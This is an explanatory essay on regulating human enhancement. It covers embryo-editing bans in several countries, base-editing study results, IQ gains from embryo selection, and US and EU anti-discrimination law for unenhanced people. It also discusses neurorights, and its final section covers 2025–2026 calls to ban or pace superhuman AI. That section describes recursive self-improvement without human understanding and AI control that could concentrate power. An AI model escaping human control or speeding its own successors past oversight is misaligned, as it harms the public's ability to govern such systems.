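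The same Act lets scientists edit embryos for research under a licence, provided they stop within 14 days. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, led by the University of Cambridge with several British fertility clinics (University of Cambridge, 2026). The researchers disabled the gene NANOG to learn what it does, and found that the edited embryos had a poorer inner cell mass, the cluster of cells that forms the fetus. The intended change appeared in 39 of 46 samples from the embryos' outer layer, but only 17 samples had both copies of the gene edited throughout. A neighbouring letter of DNA also changed in 10 of the 12 embryos that developed furthest.

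The United States has no criminal statute on edited babies. It relies on a provision in the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and the trial may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to receive any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. Because that alone might have let a trial begin by default when the agency did not respond, the provision also prevents any such application from taking effect.

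The budget provision is addressed to the FDA, so nobody can go to prison for violating it. A doctor who went ahead without an approved application would, however, break the general law on medicines, which carries up to a year in prison for a first offence and more for fraud. A separate budget rule bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but privately funded laboratories may edit embryos in most states. The FDA also treats mitochondrial replacement as covered by the ban on applications, so American clinics cannot offer the procedure, which British clinics provide under licence.

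The American ban lapses unless Congress renews it in the budget. In 2019 the congressman in charge of the FDA's budget left it out of his draft, and a committee put it back after colleagues objected. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that he came to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted. Another member, Nita Lowey, accepted the ban but complained that it was a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of individual cases. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) lists the ban as still part of the budget, in Section 734 of the bill for fiscal 2027, which the House passed on 4 June 2026.

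Japan also began with research guidelines that carried no penalties. In December 2025 a government panel concluded that they needed the force of law, as Kyodo News reported in *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025). The panel argued that nobody could yet assess the risks properly and that unexpected effects might pass to later generations. On 17 July 2026 parliament passed a law that forbids anyone to implant an edited embryo in a human or an animal. The penalty is up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen (about $64,000), or both.

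The Japanese text is more precise than the Chinese one. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Genome-editing of babies to be banned in Japan under govt-proposed Bill* reports that the ban includes embryos made from edited eggs or sperm. Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* adds that it covers embryos from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains lawful, but researchers must send the government a plan and wait 60 days, during which officials can order changes. The government expected the law to take effect a year after promulgation, so the old guidelines probably apply until the summer of 2027.

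In the Chinese, British and Japanese statutes, the main offence is putting the embryo into a body, so the main offender is the clinician. Parents who asked for the edit could at most be liable as accomplices. Penalising clinicians is sensible if the aim is to prevent births, because a couple cannot do the procedure without professional help.

### Companies and a gentler editing tool

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They feared that reckless editing of embryos would discredit their own work on treating patients. A group of scientists had asked for a five-year moratorium in 2019. Neither request had legal force, and by 2025 investors were funding heritable editing.

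Undark (2026) names three American start-ups that were considering edited pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then launched Origin Genomics. Origin says it will correct genes for severe inherited diseases, work only in the United States, and submit its research to an independent ethics board. An ethics board cannot lift the federal ban. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) describes Bootstrap Bio's technology as intended to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits.

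Tie has suggested getting around the federal ban through state "Right to Try" laws, which let gravely ill patients take medicines that the FDA has not approved, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The centre campaigns against heritable editing, but its scepticism seems justified. Most of these laws require the medicine to have passed an early trial in humans, which the budget provision prevents, and a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law. It is also unclear who the gravely ill patient would be.

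The technology has improved. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, posted on 1 June 2026, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues tested a tool that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The team, led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University in New York, injected it into one-cell human embryos. One target was PCSK9, a gene whose loss lowers cholesterol. The others were HBG1 and HBG2, two nearly identical genes, where the edit keeps the body producing fetal haemoglobin, which eases sickle-cell disease.

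The results depended heavily on how the team delivered the editor. When they injected RNA from which the cell makes the editor, 76 per cent of the cells they tested had the change in both copies of the PCSK9 gene, but every embryo stopped developing within days. When they injected the finished protein into fertilised eggs, about a third of the embryos reached the later stages at which clinics transfer embryos, or the stage just before. In this group, 61 per cent of cells had the change in both copies, 23 per cent had it in one, and 16 per cent had no change.

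The older CRISPR tool did much more damage at the same places. In embryos treated with it, 35 per cent of the attempts to copy the target genes for analysis failed, which suggests missing or broken DNA. None failed after base editing. But two kinds of error remained:

- Seven of the nine embryos from which the team tested several cells were mosaic. This is a serious problem for a clinic, because it tests cells from the outer layer of an embryo, which forms the placenta, and they may differ from the cells that become the child.
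- The editor aimed at the haemoglobin genes also changed DNA at 11 of 14 other places the team checked. At the worst of these, about 37 per cent of the DNA readings showed an edit. The PCSK9 editor was far more accurate, with one unintended site at a rate below 1 per cent.

Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use premature, but Alexis Komor, who helped invent base editing, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports her suggestion that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American scientists. Any such agreement was not very firm, since a laboratory in Oregon had published work on edited human embryos in 2017. The commercial links are newer. Three of the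 paper's authors work at Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company, and Tangermann reports that another such company, Nucleus Genomics, is supporting the research.

The June version of the study found no large deletions after base editing, and its title included that finding. The version published in *Nature* in September reported that large deletions had occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR. In AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), Egli says nobody can currently use the method safely in patients and hopes the results will discourage clinics from trying. Regulators have good reason not to rely on a first report of success, since this one was revised within three months.

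### Choosing among embryos

The Chinese and Japanese offences and the American budget provision, like Article 13, do not cover embryo selection. Several American companies sell predictions of an embryo's intelligence to couples who want to select embryos on that basis. The companies compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants.

Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten gives an expected gain of about 6.5 IQ points over choosing one at random. In 2025 the American company Herasight reported a score with a correlation of about 0.4 with general cognitive ability, among the strongest published so far. Intelligence tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so predictions from this score would have a standard deviation of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points across the whole population. Embryos from one couple are siblings, and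 their predictions vary only about 0.71 times as much as those of strangers, which reduces the standard deviation to about 4.2 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 4.2 × 1.54 is about 6.5 points.

This is probably near the top of the realistic range. Part of a score's predictive power can come from the homes parents provide rather than the genes they pass on, and that part does not help distinguish siblings. If the correlation within families is 0.3, the gain falls to about 5 points. It also falls to about 5 if the couple has five usable embryos instead of ten, and to less than 4 if both are true. The scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. A 2019 study by Karavani and colleagues in *Cell*, which used the weaker scores of the time, estimated a gain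 of about 2.5 points from ten embryos.

The result for any one child is much less certain than the average. Siblings differ by many points for reasons the score does not capture. Even with the optimistic figure of 6.5, the chosen child has roughly a one in four chance of scoring below the average the couple could expect without selection.

A gain of 6.5 points would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 67th percentile. That is a real advantage in competing for university places, but it is far smaller than the gap in the society Wikler imagined, where the majority is as far above Anna as she is above people whom courts now judge incompetent, a difference of at least 30 points. More accurate scores would not produce a gap that large either, because Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing among ten embryos would add only about 11.5 points even if the score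 captured all the relevant genetic effects.

For now, parents who want a more intelligent child have little reason to break these laws, because embryo selection is lawful and can raise intelligence more than editing can. Each of the common variants linked to intelligence changes test scores by a fraction of a point. If every successful edit added 0.3 points, it would take about 22 edits to match a gain of 6.5 points from selection. If each edit independently succeeded in both copies of its gene in 61 per cent of cells, the rate for PCSK9, only about one cell in 50,000 would have all 22.

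Repeated embryo selection, using eggs and sperm grown from embryonic stem cells, could produce much larger gains. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, before allowing for diminishing returns. British law blocks this by permitting only eggs from a woman's ovaries, and Japan's new law covers embryos made with eggs or sperm from stem cells. The Chinese offence refers only to edited and cloned embryos. For someone in Anna's position, these little-noticed stem cell clauses could matter more than the ban on editing.

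Britain also restricts selection among unedited embryos. Clinics may test embryos only for certain purposes, chiefly to avoid serious inherited conditions, so they cannot rank them by predicted intelligence. But *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that couples were using data protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight for ranking. They could then ask their clinic to transfer a particular embryo without giving the reason. Regulators would find it much harder to stop parents from getting a ranking this way than to stop clinics from offering one.

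### Detection, borders and expiry

The bans are easier to enforce because an edited embryo has to pass through a fertility clinic to become a child. The number of clinics is limited, their staff can lose their professional licences, and governments already inspect many of them. Britain's regulator licenses every clinic and keeps records of treatment. Japan will require researchers who edit embryos to notify the government and keep records. A ban without inspectors would be much weaker, because the transfer of an edited embryo looks the same as any other transfer.

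He Jiankui's case shows how much detection can depend on luck. His team forged an ethics approval, and the authorities seem not to have noticed the pregnancies. The world found out because the trial was in a public register and he wanted recognition. A clinic that wanted only to satisfy a paying couple would have no reason to publish anything. No further edited births have become known. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the bans work, especially since the procedure was unsafe and offered most parents little.

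Base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, could make it harder to detect an edited child after birth. Every child has several dozen new single-letter changes that neither parent carries, and one deliberate change could pass for another of these. To find it, inspectors would need the parents' DNA and some idea of where to look. Edits to dozens of well-known variants, the kind most likely to threaten the standing of unenhanced people, would be easier to spot.

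A government can usually stop a plan it knows about in advance. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to produce more edited babies. The co-chair of WHO's expert committee said the committee could not provide direct oversight, but Russia, according to Annas, prohibited the experiment. A ban is harder to enforce when a company can choose which country to work in. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. If a British couple had an embryo edited and implanted there, the British Act would not apply to the clinic, and Britain could hardly refuse to admit the child.

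Criminal statutes last until a parliament repeals them, which takes time and a public debate. The American provision can lapse if a committee leaves it out of a budget and nobody restores it. Clinics would still need approval from the FDA, which regulates new treatments, but a company could apply for a trial and the agency could allow it. Case-by-case review would replace prohibition without a vote in Congress on whether edited children are acceptable.

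The reasons for a ban also affect how long it lasts. Japan's panel relied mainly on unknown risks and left open the possibility of clinical use in the future. A ban based on safety loses its justification at about the time editing becomes reliable enough to enhance people, which is when Anna would need the ban most. Technical progress alone would not satisfy the 2015 summit's second condition, societal consensus, but none of the four laws requires that consensus before a government lifts its ban.

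## Protection for people who decline enhancement

If governments lift these bans, some people will still decline to be enhanced. Suppose a large chain of American private schools announces that it will hire only teachers who have an edited genome or a memory implant. Anna, the unenhanced schoolteacher, wants neither, and the chain turns her down without looking at her record. Her legal options depend largely on how the chain finds out that she is unenhanced.

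### Genetic discrimination

The obvious law to try is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which Congress passed partly so that Americans could take genetic tests without fearing for their jobs or health insurance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2011) bars employers from refusing to hire people because of their genetic information and, with a few exceptions, from requesting, requiring or buying it. The chain would therefore break the law just by asking Anna for a DNA sample.

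The chain could not defend itself by saying that an ordinary memory is not a disease. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), a company that stored goods for grocery shops had asked employees for cheek swabs to find out who kept defecating in one of its warehouses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia rejected the company's argument that GINA covered only tests for a predisposition to illness, and ruled for two employees who had given samples.

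The chain might instead ask applicants for a certificate from the clinic that edited them. The current definition of genetic information, in eCFR's *Definitions specific to GINA*, covers genetic tests, family medical history and the receipt of "genetic services" (testing, counselling or education), but does not list editing. A clinic would almost certainly test an embryo it had edited, so the certificate would probably reveal a genetic test, and asking for it would be unlawful. But the definition expressly excludes a person's age. In the first decades nearly all edited people would be young, so an employer could exclude most unedited people by hiring only those under 25. Federal age discrimination law would not protect Anna if she were 35, because it covers only people aged 40 or over.

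The chain could get round GINA more simply by setting a memory exam. Suppose 60% of edited applicants pass it, compared with 15% of unedited ones. If the two groups differed in race or sex, the unsuccessful applicants could claim disparate impact, meaning that a rule excludes one group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended. The chain would then have to show that the exam was related to the job and necessary for its business. GINA rules out disparate-impact claims, though it provided for a commission to reconsider the point after six years. Ajunwa (2009) argues in *Genetic Data and Civil Rights* that Congress should allow such claims.

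That reform would help Anna if the exam required a better memory than teaching does, but not if the chain could show that teachers with better recall taught better. GINA stops employers from treating healthy people as though they already had illnesses that their genes only put them at risk of. But Anna's rivals do have better memories, and an employer can measure the difference without any genetic information.

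The Act also leaves gaps in protection for unenhanced people, both at work and outside it. According to *Genetic Discrimination*, from the US government's genome research institute (NHGRI), GINA exempts the armed forces and employers with fewer than 15 employees. It binds health insurers but not companies that sell life, disability or long-term care insurance. Suppose two in every 1,000 unedited people of Anna's age die each year, compared with one in 1,000 edited people. On a $500,000 policy, a life insurer expects to pay out $1,000 a year for each unedited customer and $500 for each edited one, so it has a reason to charge Anna about twice as much. Federal law would let it ask applicants for genetic test results that show whether they are edited.

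Some states go further. California's version of the Act, passed in 2011, also covers housing, education, emergency medical services and mortgage lending, so a bank there could not refuse Anna a mortgage for lacking an edited gene variant. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (2025) recommends extending the federal Act to the areas it leaves out and updating the legal definition of genetic data. *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* (Park, Baruch and Cohen, 2026) points out that genomic medicine was at an early stage when GINA became law, whereas researchers can now estimate an individual's risks from studies of large populations. An employer's request for a polygenic score of intelligence would probably still be unlawful, because calculating the score requires an analysis of the applicant's DNA.

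### When most people are enhanced

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gives the people it covers more protection than GINA does. An employer may not use a test that tends to screen out disabled people unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer must also make reasonable accommodations, such as extra time or special equipment, unless they would cause undue hardship. Anna could use these rights to challenge the exam, but only if the law counted her as disabled.

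The regulations in the Federal Register (2011) define a disability as an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity "as compared to most people in the general population". Major life activities include learning, concentrating and thinking. Suppose ordinary adults remember 10 items from a long list after an hour and enhanced adults remember 40. Anna, who is unenhanced, remembers 10. She remembers as much as most people while one adult in ten is enhanced. Once seven in ten are enhanced, she remembers a quarter as much as most people, though her memory has not changed. This resembles the relative view of competence that Wikler described, but here the comparison could give her legal protection rather than lead to her being placed under a guardian.

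The comparison might not move so easily if people improved their memories with implants. Courts must ignore the benefits of "mitigating measures", such as medicines and hearing aids, when they decide whether someone is disabled. The regulations don't specify whether to ignore those benefits in the rest of the population too. If courts did, widespread memory implants would leave the baseline where it is today, but widespread genome editing would raise it, because people can't remove their genetic edits as they can a device.

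Anna would also have to show that she has an impairment, which the regulations define as a disorder or condition of the body or mind. The official guidance excludes traits such as height and muscle tone if they are within the "normal" range and do not result from a physiological disorder. It also excludes poor judgement and lack of education. If "normal" means whatever is common, Anna's memory could one day fall outside the range, but that might not make it an impairment. Federal appeals courts have held that obesity, even far outside the normal range, is an impairment only if a physiological disorder causes it. By the same reasoning, a memory like Anna's would not be an impairment, however unusual, unless doctors began to describe it as a disorder.

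People who decline enhancement might one day count as disabled. In IEET's *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*, Hughes notes that illiteracy was the human norm until the last century. Difficulty with reading mattered little when few people read, but US law now lists specific learning disabilities among its examples of mental impairments. Bockman, in *Cybernetic-Enhancement Technology and the Future of Disability Law*, expects that society may come to see healthy unenhanced people as disabled, and concludes that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is poorly equipped for this because Congress never considered that an ordinary capacity might be an impairment. National Law Review's *Human Augmentation* says the Act's standard for an able person is the average human with all original parts intact. Congress probably had that standard in mind when it passed the Act in 1990 and amended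 it in 2008, but the regulations compare a person with "most people" and don't mention original parts.

The result is therefore uncertain and could be perverse. Suppose Ben has amnesia, and an implant gives him a better memory than any unenhanced person has. The law ignores the benefits of his implant, so he is still legally disabled and can claim accommodations. Anna, who remembers far less than he does, may have no claim. She also could not complain that the chain preferred Ben for his implant, because the regulations bar claims of discrimination for lacking a disability.

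An applicant can also use the ADA if an employer rejects her because it regards her as impaired, even if she has no real limitation. Anna would have a good case if the chain's managers wrote that unenhanced teachers suffer from "memory deficiency". She would probably lose if they wrote instead that her memory was normal and that they wanted something better, which is the wording the chain's lawyers would recommend.

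Even if Anna qualified, she would have to be able to do the essential parts of the job with reasonable accommodation. A searchable database of pupils' work might make up for her weaker memory in most classrooms. It would be less useful if the chain had redesigned its lessons around teachers who recall every essay instantly. Officially labelling ordinary brains as impaired would also weaken the protection against guardianship that Anna has under English law.

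Two other approaches would avoid the label. *Accommodating Every Body*, by Stein, Silvers and colleagues, proposes that employers accommodate anyone who can work and needs an accommodation, whether or not they count as disabled. This would give Anna her database without a diagnosis, though employers would face many more requests. The ADA rules already contain a narrower model. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled against very short-sighted twin sisters whom an airline had rejected as pilots, because with glasses they were not disabled. Congress later rejected the Court's reasoning, and under the current rules an employer may test applicants' uncorrected vision only if the test is job-related and necessary. Anyone harmed by such a test may challenge it, disabled or not. Legislators could write the same rule for enhancement, so that an employer that insists on an edited genome or an implant would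 have to show that the job needs it, and any rejected applicant could sue.

### Implant laws and the European rules

GINA does not cover memory implants, because they are not genetic. Around a dozen American states ban compulsory microchips, but their legislators were mostly thinking of identification tags that an employer could use to track staff. Whether one of these laws would help Anna depends on its wording.

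- Wisconsin's law, the first, forbids anyone to require a person to undergo the implanting of a microchip. It doesn't define "microchip", so it could plausibly cover a memory chip.
- California's law covers only devices that can transmit personal information, and a memory implant might not do so. But it defines compulsion broadly, and making a job or promotion conditional on the implant is enough.
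- Missouri's law protects employees from identification chips and does not mention applicants.
- Indiana's law of 2020 protects applicants as well as employees, refers to implanted devices in general, and also forbids employers to make extra pay or benefits conditional on having one.

The chain would probably break Indiana law by requiring an implant, but it could still require an edited genome or give its memory exam. The statutes also allow employees to get implants voluntarily. In 2017 several dozen employees of Three Square Market, a technology company in Wisconsin, voluntarily accepted chips that opened doors and paid for snacks. If a chip improved memory and the volunteers got the promotions, their colleagues would feel pressure to get one too, which none of these laws, except perhaps Indiana's, addresses.

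European law concentrates on the data. Marot (2018) explains in *Human Enhancement Technologies* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats genetic information as sensitive and forbids processing it unless a listed exception applies. Non-binding Council of Europe recommendations take the same approach to employment and insurance. If the chain opened a school in Berlin, it would struggle to justify collecting applicants' genetic data. Explicit consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that people who need a job can consent freely. Information about a memory implant might count as health data, which has similar protection. These rules would not stop the chain from setting the exam.

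The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on "genetic features", but it is addressed mainly to EU institutions and to governments applying EU law. The EU directive on equal treatment at work covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not genetic features. Its protection of religion or belief might still help some people who decline enhancement. A worker whose religion forbade enhancement could argue that an employer's policy of favouring enhanced workers put people of her faith at a particular disadvantage, and the employer would have to justify the policy. American employers must likewise accommodate religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. Someone who declined an implant because brain surgery is risky would have no such claim, although that reason may be at least as good.

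Equality law in general has trouble with this kind of loss. In *Regulating human enhancement technology*, Agarwal (2024) finds that existing laws can address some harms of enhancement case by case but fail to capture unfair competition, and that international human rights law is also deficient here. Agarwal proposes a model that considers whether a situation is competitive, whether winners gain socially or economically, and whether the enhancement is positional, meaning valuable because others lack it. The model then places the enhancement on a spectrum. A teaching post is clearly competitive and brings an income. A better memory is only partly positional, because it helps a teacher win the post over Anna but may also help the pupils. A regulator who protected Anna would have to consider what the pupils lost.

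### Neurorights

Neurorights are proposed human rights against the misuse of neurotechnology, which records or alters brain activity. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four in a 2017 article, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. Mental privacy would protect brain data, mental integrity would protect people from harmful interference with their brains, and psychological continuity would protect their sense of being the same person over time. The fourth, cognitive liberty, is the closest to Anna's case. Other writers use that term for a freedom to use neurotechnology as well as to refuse it, but Ienca and Andorno concentrate on refusing coercive uses. The Neurorights Foundation, which the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste helped to establish, also lists a right of fair access to enhancement, which Ienca and Andorno do not propose.

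If the government ordered teachers to have implants, cognitive liberty would plainly let Anna refuse. It is less clear that the school chain coerces her by offering a job on terms she dislikes. As long as other schools hire unenhanced teachers, she can work elsewhere. If every school requires implants, she can't teach without one, even though no single employer has excluded her from the profession.

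Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. Legislation must regulate the use of this technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment creates no express right to refuse enhancement and does not mention fair access. An unenhanced job applicant could argue that a compulsory implant would violate her mental integrity. She could not easily make the same argument against a school that hired someone else, because the school would not have interfered with her brain.

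The Chilean Supreme Court first applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain, made by the American company Emotiv. Under the free licence he could not export his recordings, which the company kept in its cloud. A lower court dismissed his complaint, but the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. The case concerned privacy and consent to research, so the court decided nothing about refusing enhancement. But the ruling shows that someone in Chile can use these constitutional rights against a private company, which Anna would need to do.

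UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, which implies that people may refuse, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It advises against nontherapeutic use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and recommends that governments keep neurotechnology inclusive and affordable. Like UNESCO's genome declaration, it does not bind states, and a job applicant rejected for declining enhancement could not sue under it.

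Critics object that neurorights duplicate older rights. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz has argued that advocates should develop existing law, such as the right to freedom of thought, before proposing new rights. Hopkins (2008) objects more generally, in *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?*, that people now claim rights to everything from paid holidays to a unique genetic identity. Hopkins argues that such claims weaken the language of rights because there is no agreed way to tell a real right from a strong desire. Ienca and Andorno anticipate this worry. They accept that a new human right should protect something very important from a serious and common threat without placing excessive burdens on others, and they think the rights they propose meet this test.

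The objection is convincing as far as the right to refuse is concerned. A surgeon who put a chip in Anna's head without her consent would already be committing a crime almost everywhere, and the EU Charter protects mental integrity. Existing law protects her much less from what she may lose by refusing, and most neurorights have the same gap. Fair access does not fill this gap, because free implants would help people who want one and cannot pay, but would also raise the share of enhanced teachers and leave Anna further behind the average.

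### Bognar's argument about people who refuse

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) considers a society where enhancement is safe, effective and affordable for nearly everyone. It makes people healthier, more intelligent and longer-lived. The state regulates it well and forces it on nobody, and its widespread use creates no collective problems. But many citizens distrust scientists, companies and the government, and decline it. Bognar compares them to people who refused COVID-19 vaccines, and calls their attitude "knowledge resistance", an irrational refusal to accept or look at available evidence. After some generations, the refusers' descendants form an underclass, although everyone still has the same civil and political rights.

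Bognar asks whether a liberal state owes anything to people who decline enhancement. John Rawls's theory of justice requires that people have equal liberties and that economic inequalities benefit the worst off. Bognar thinks a society where some people decline enhancement could meet both conditions, since more capable people may produce growth that helps everyone. It would fail Rawls's further requirement that people compete for positions on fair terms. The usual remedy is to offer the disadvantaged what others have, but the state has already offered them enhancement.

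Luck egalitarians hold that inequality is unjust if some people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, whether people who refuse enhancement have a claim depends on whether their refusal was a choice. Their refusal partly reflects the communities they grew up in, but society normally expects competent adults to respond to evidence. Bognar borrows a test from the philosopher Shlomi Segall, which treats a disadvantage as a matter of circumstance if society could not reasonably expect the person to avoid it. Bognar argues that all liberals should agree that society cannot reasonably expect people to use enhancement, because that decision is personal. Bognar concludes that the disadvantage is chosen and that the state has no duty to remove it or compensate for it.

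This conclusion seems to be the reverse of what Segall's test implies. If Anna can avoid her disadvantage only by accepting an implant, and society cannot reasonably expect her to accept one, then it cannot reasonably expect her to avoid the disadvantage, and the test would give her a claim to compensation. Bognar could drop the test and say that competent adults must bear the consequences of their free choices. That is a common view, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that it would let a state abandon an injured driver who had recklessly gone without insurance. Most liberal states treat such drivers anyway.

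Relational egalitarians care more about whether citizens dominate one another than about who has what, so they can object to an underclass of unenhanced people even if its members chose their position. Bognar replies that the state could prevent this hierarchy only by restricting enhancement, which would favour the moral outlook of people who consider genes sacred over that of people who don't. On Bognar's view, a liberal state should be neutral between these outlooks, and if it is, the hierarchy will develop.

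A ban on enhancement faces this dilemma, but the state has milder options. It could forbid the school chain to demand more memory than teaching needs, which would leave everyone free to enhance. The justification for this rule, that no group of citizens should shut another out of ordinary work, does not depend on whether genes are sacred. Laws against religious discrimination similarly protect believers without endorsing their beliefs. The rule would have unequal effects, but Bognar acknowledges that liberals disagree about whether neutrality applies to a policy's effects or only to its justification. Bognar also notes that the unenhanced might win elections and oppress the enhanced. The same kind of rule would then protect the enhanced.

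Bognar's argument depends heavily on these assumptions. New medical technology seldom reaches everyone at once, so in practice many people would be unenhanced because of cost or delay. Bognar also assumes that enhancement is unquestionably good for the people who get it, which makes refusal look irrational almost by definition. Yet it would be sensible to decline a memory implant because its maker might go bankrupt or stop updating it. The assumption that nobody is under social pressure also becomes hard to maintain as the story goes on. Once employers like the school chain prefer enhanced applicants, people accept enhancement partly to stay employable, and those who refuse are no longer choosing free of social pressure, as Bognar assumed.

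Children are the greatest difficulty for the argument from choice. Bognar mentions that some people lack enhancements because of their parents' choices, but does not treat them separately. An embryo cannot refuse an edit, so anyone who lacks an enhancement that has to take place before birth lacks it because of somebody else's decision. For luck egalitarians that is a clear case of bad luck, and it gives the child a claim even if the parents have none. The argument can apply only to enhancements that adults can accept for themselves, such as implants and some injections.

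The state would still have to decide how to meet the child's claim. Courts already overrule parents who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child, but ordinary intelligence does not threaten a child's life. Compulsory editing would also end the voluntary system that Bognar assumes. The state could help less intrusively with smaller classes, extra tuition and a free implant at 18. So a state that owed Anna nothing for declining an implant could still owe her unedited daughter a good deal. If the daughter also declined the implant, after growing up among people who distrusted it, luck egalitarians would again have to decide how far her refusal was her own choice.

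## Calls to prohibit or slow superhuman AI

Bans on gene-edited babies do not cover AI systems, which are currently the faster route to enhanced minds. Since 2025, scientists, politicians and some heads of AI companies have called for limits on AI that would surpass people. Some want a similar preventive ban, while others only want to slow the technology down.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

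On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

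Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an unusual mix of signatories to the statement, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement's page shows 71,390 signatures. The fears listed in the statement include economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties. Among the genetic instruments, only the treaty drafted by Annas and colleagues was as openly meant to protect ordinary humans from more capable minds.

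The two conditions resemble the 2015 summit's tests of safety and societal consensus for embryo editing. But the summit applied its tests to one use at a time, so agreement on correcting cystic fibrosis would not have permitted an edit to improve memory, whereas meeting the statement's conditions would lift the whole prohibition at once. The statement also requires consensus only among scientists. Its condition for the public is "strong public buy-in", which a large majority might satisfy. Neither the statement nor the summit's declaration specifies who judges whether the conditions hold.

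The scientific condition is harder to meet for AI than for embryo editing. Embryologists can count unintended edits before any child exists, but tests on today's models may reveal little about how a far more capable one would behave. The word "controllably" also doesn't specify who would control the AI. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one company would meet the scientific condition, but it could still give the company's owners power over Anna, the unenhanced schoolteacher. Only the public condition addresses that danger. According to Mowshowitz, the organisers' polling found that 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

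### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a more limited request, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want mechanisms ready for later use and do not ask anyone to change pace now.

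One signatory, Dario Amodei, heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government pacing of the most advanced work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's training or release.

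The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. At the extreme, each model would build the next without human intervention or understanding. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

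Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His plan is a preventive ban only in a limited sense, because the government could stop a particular dangerous model but companies would go on building more capable AI.

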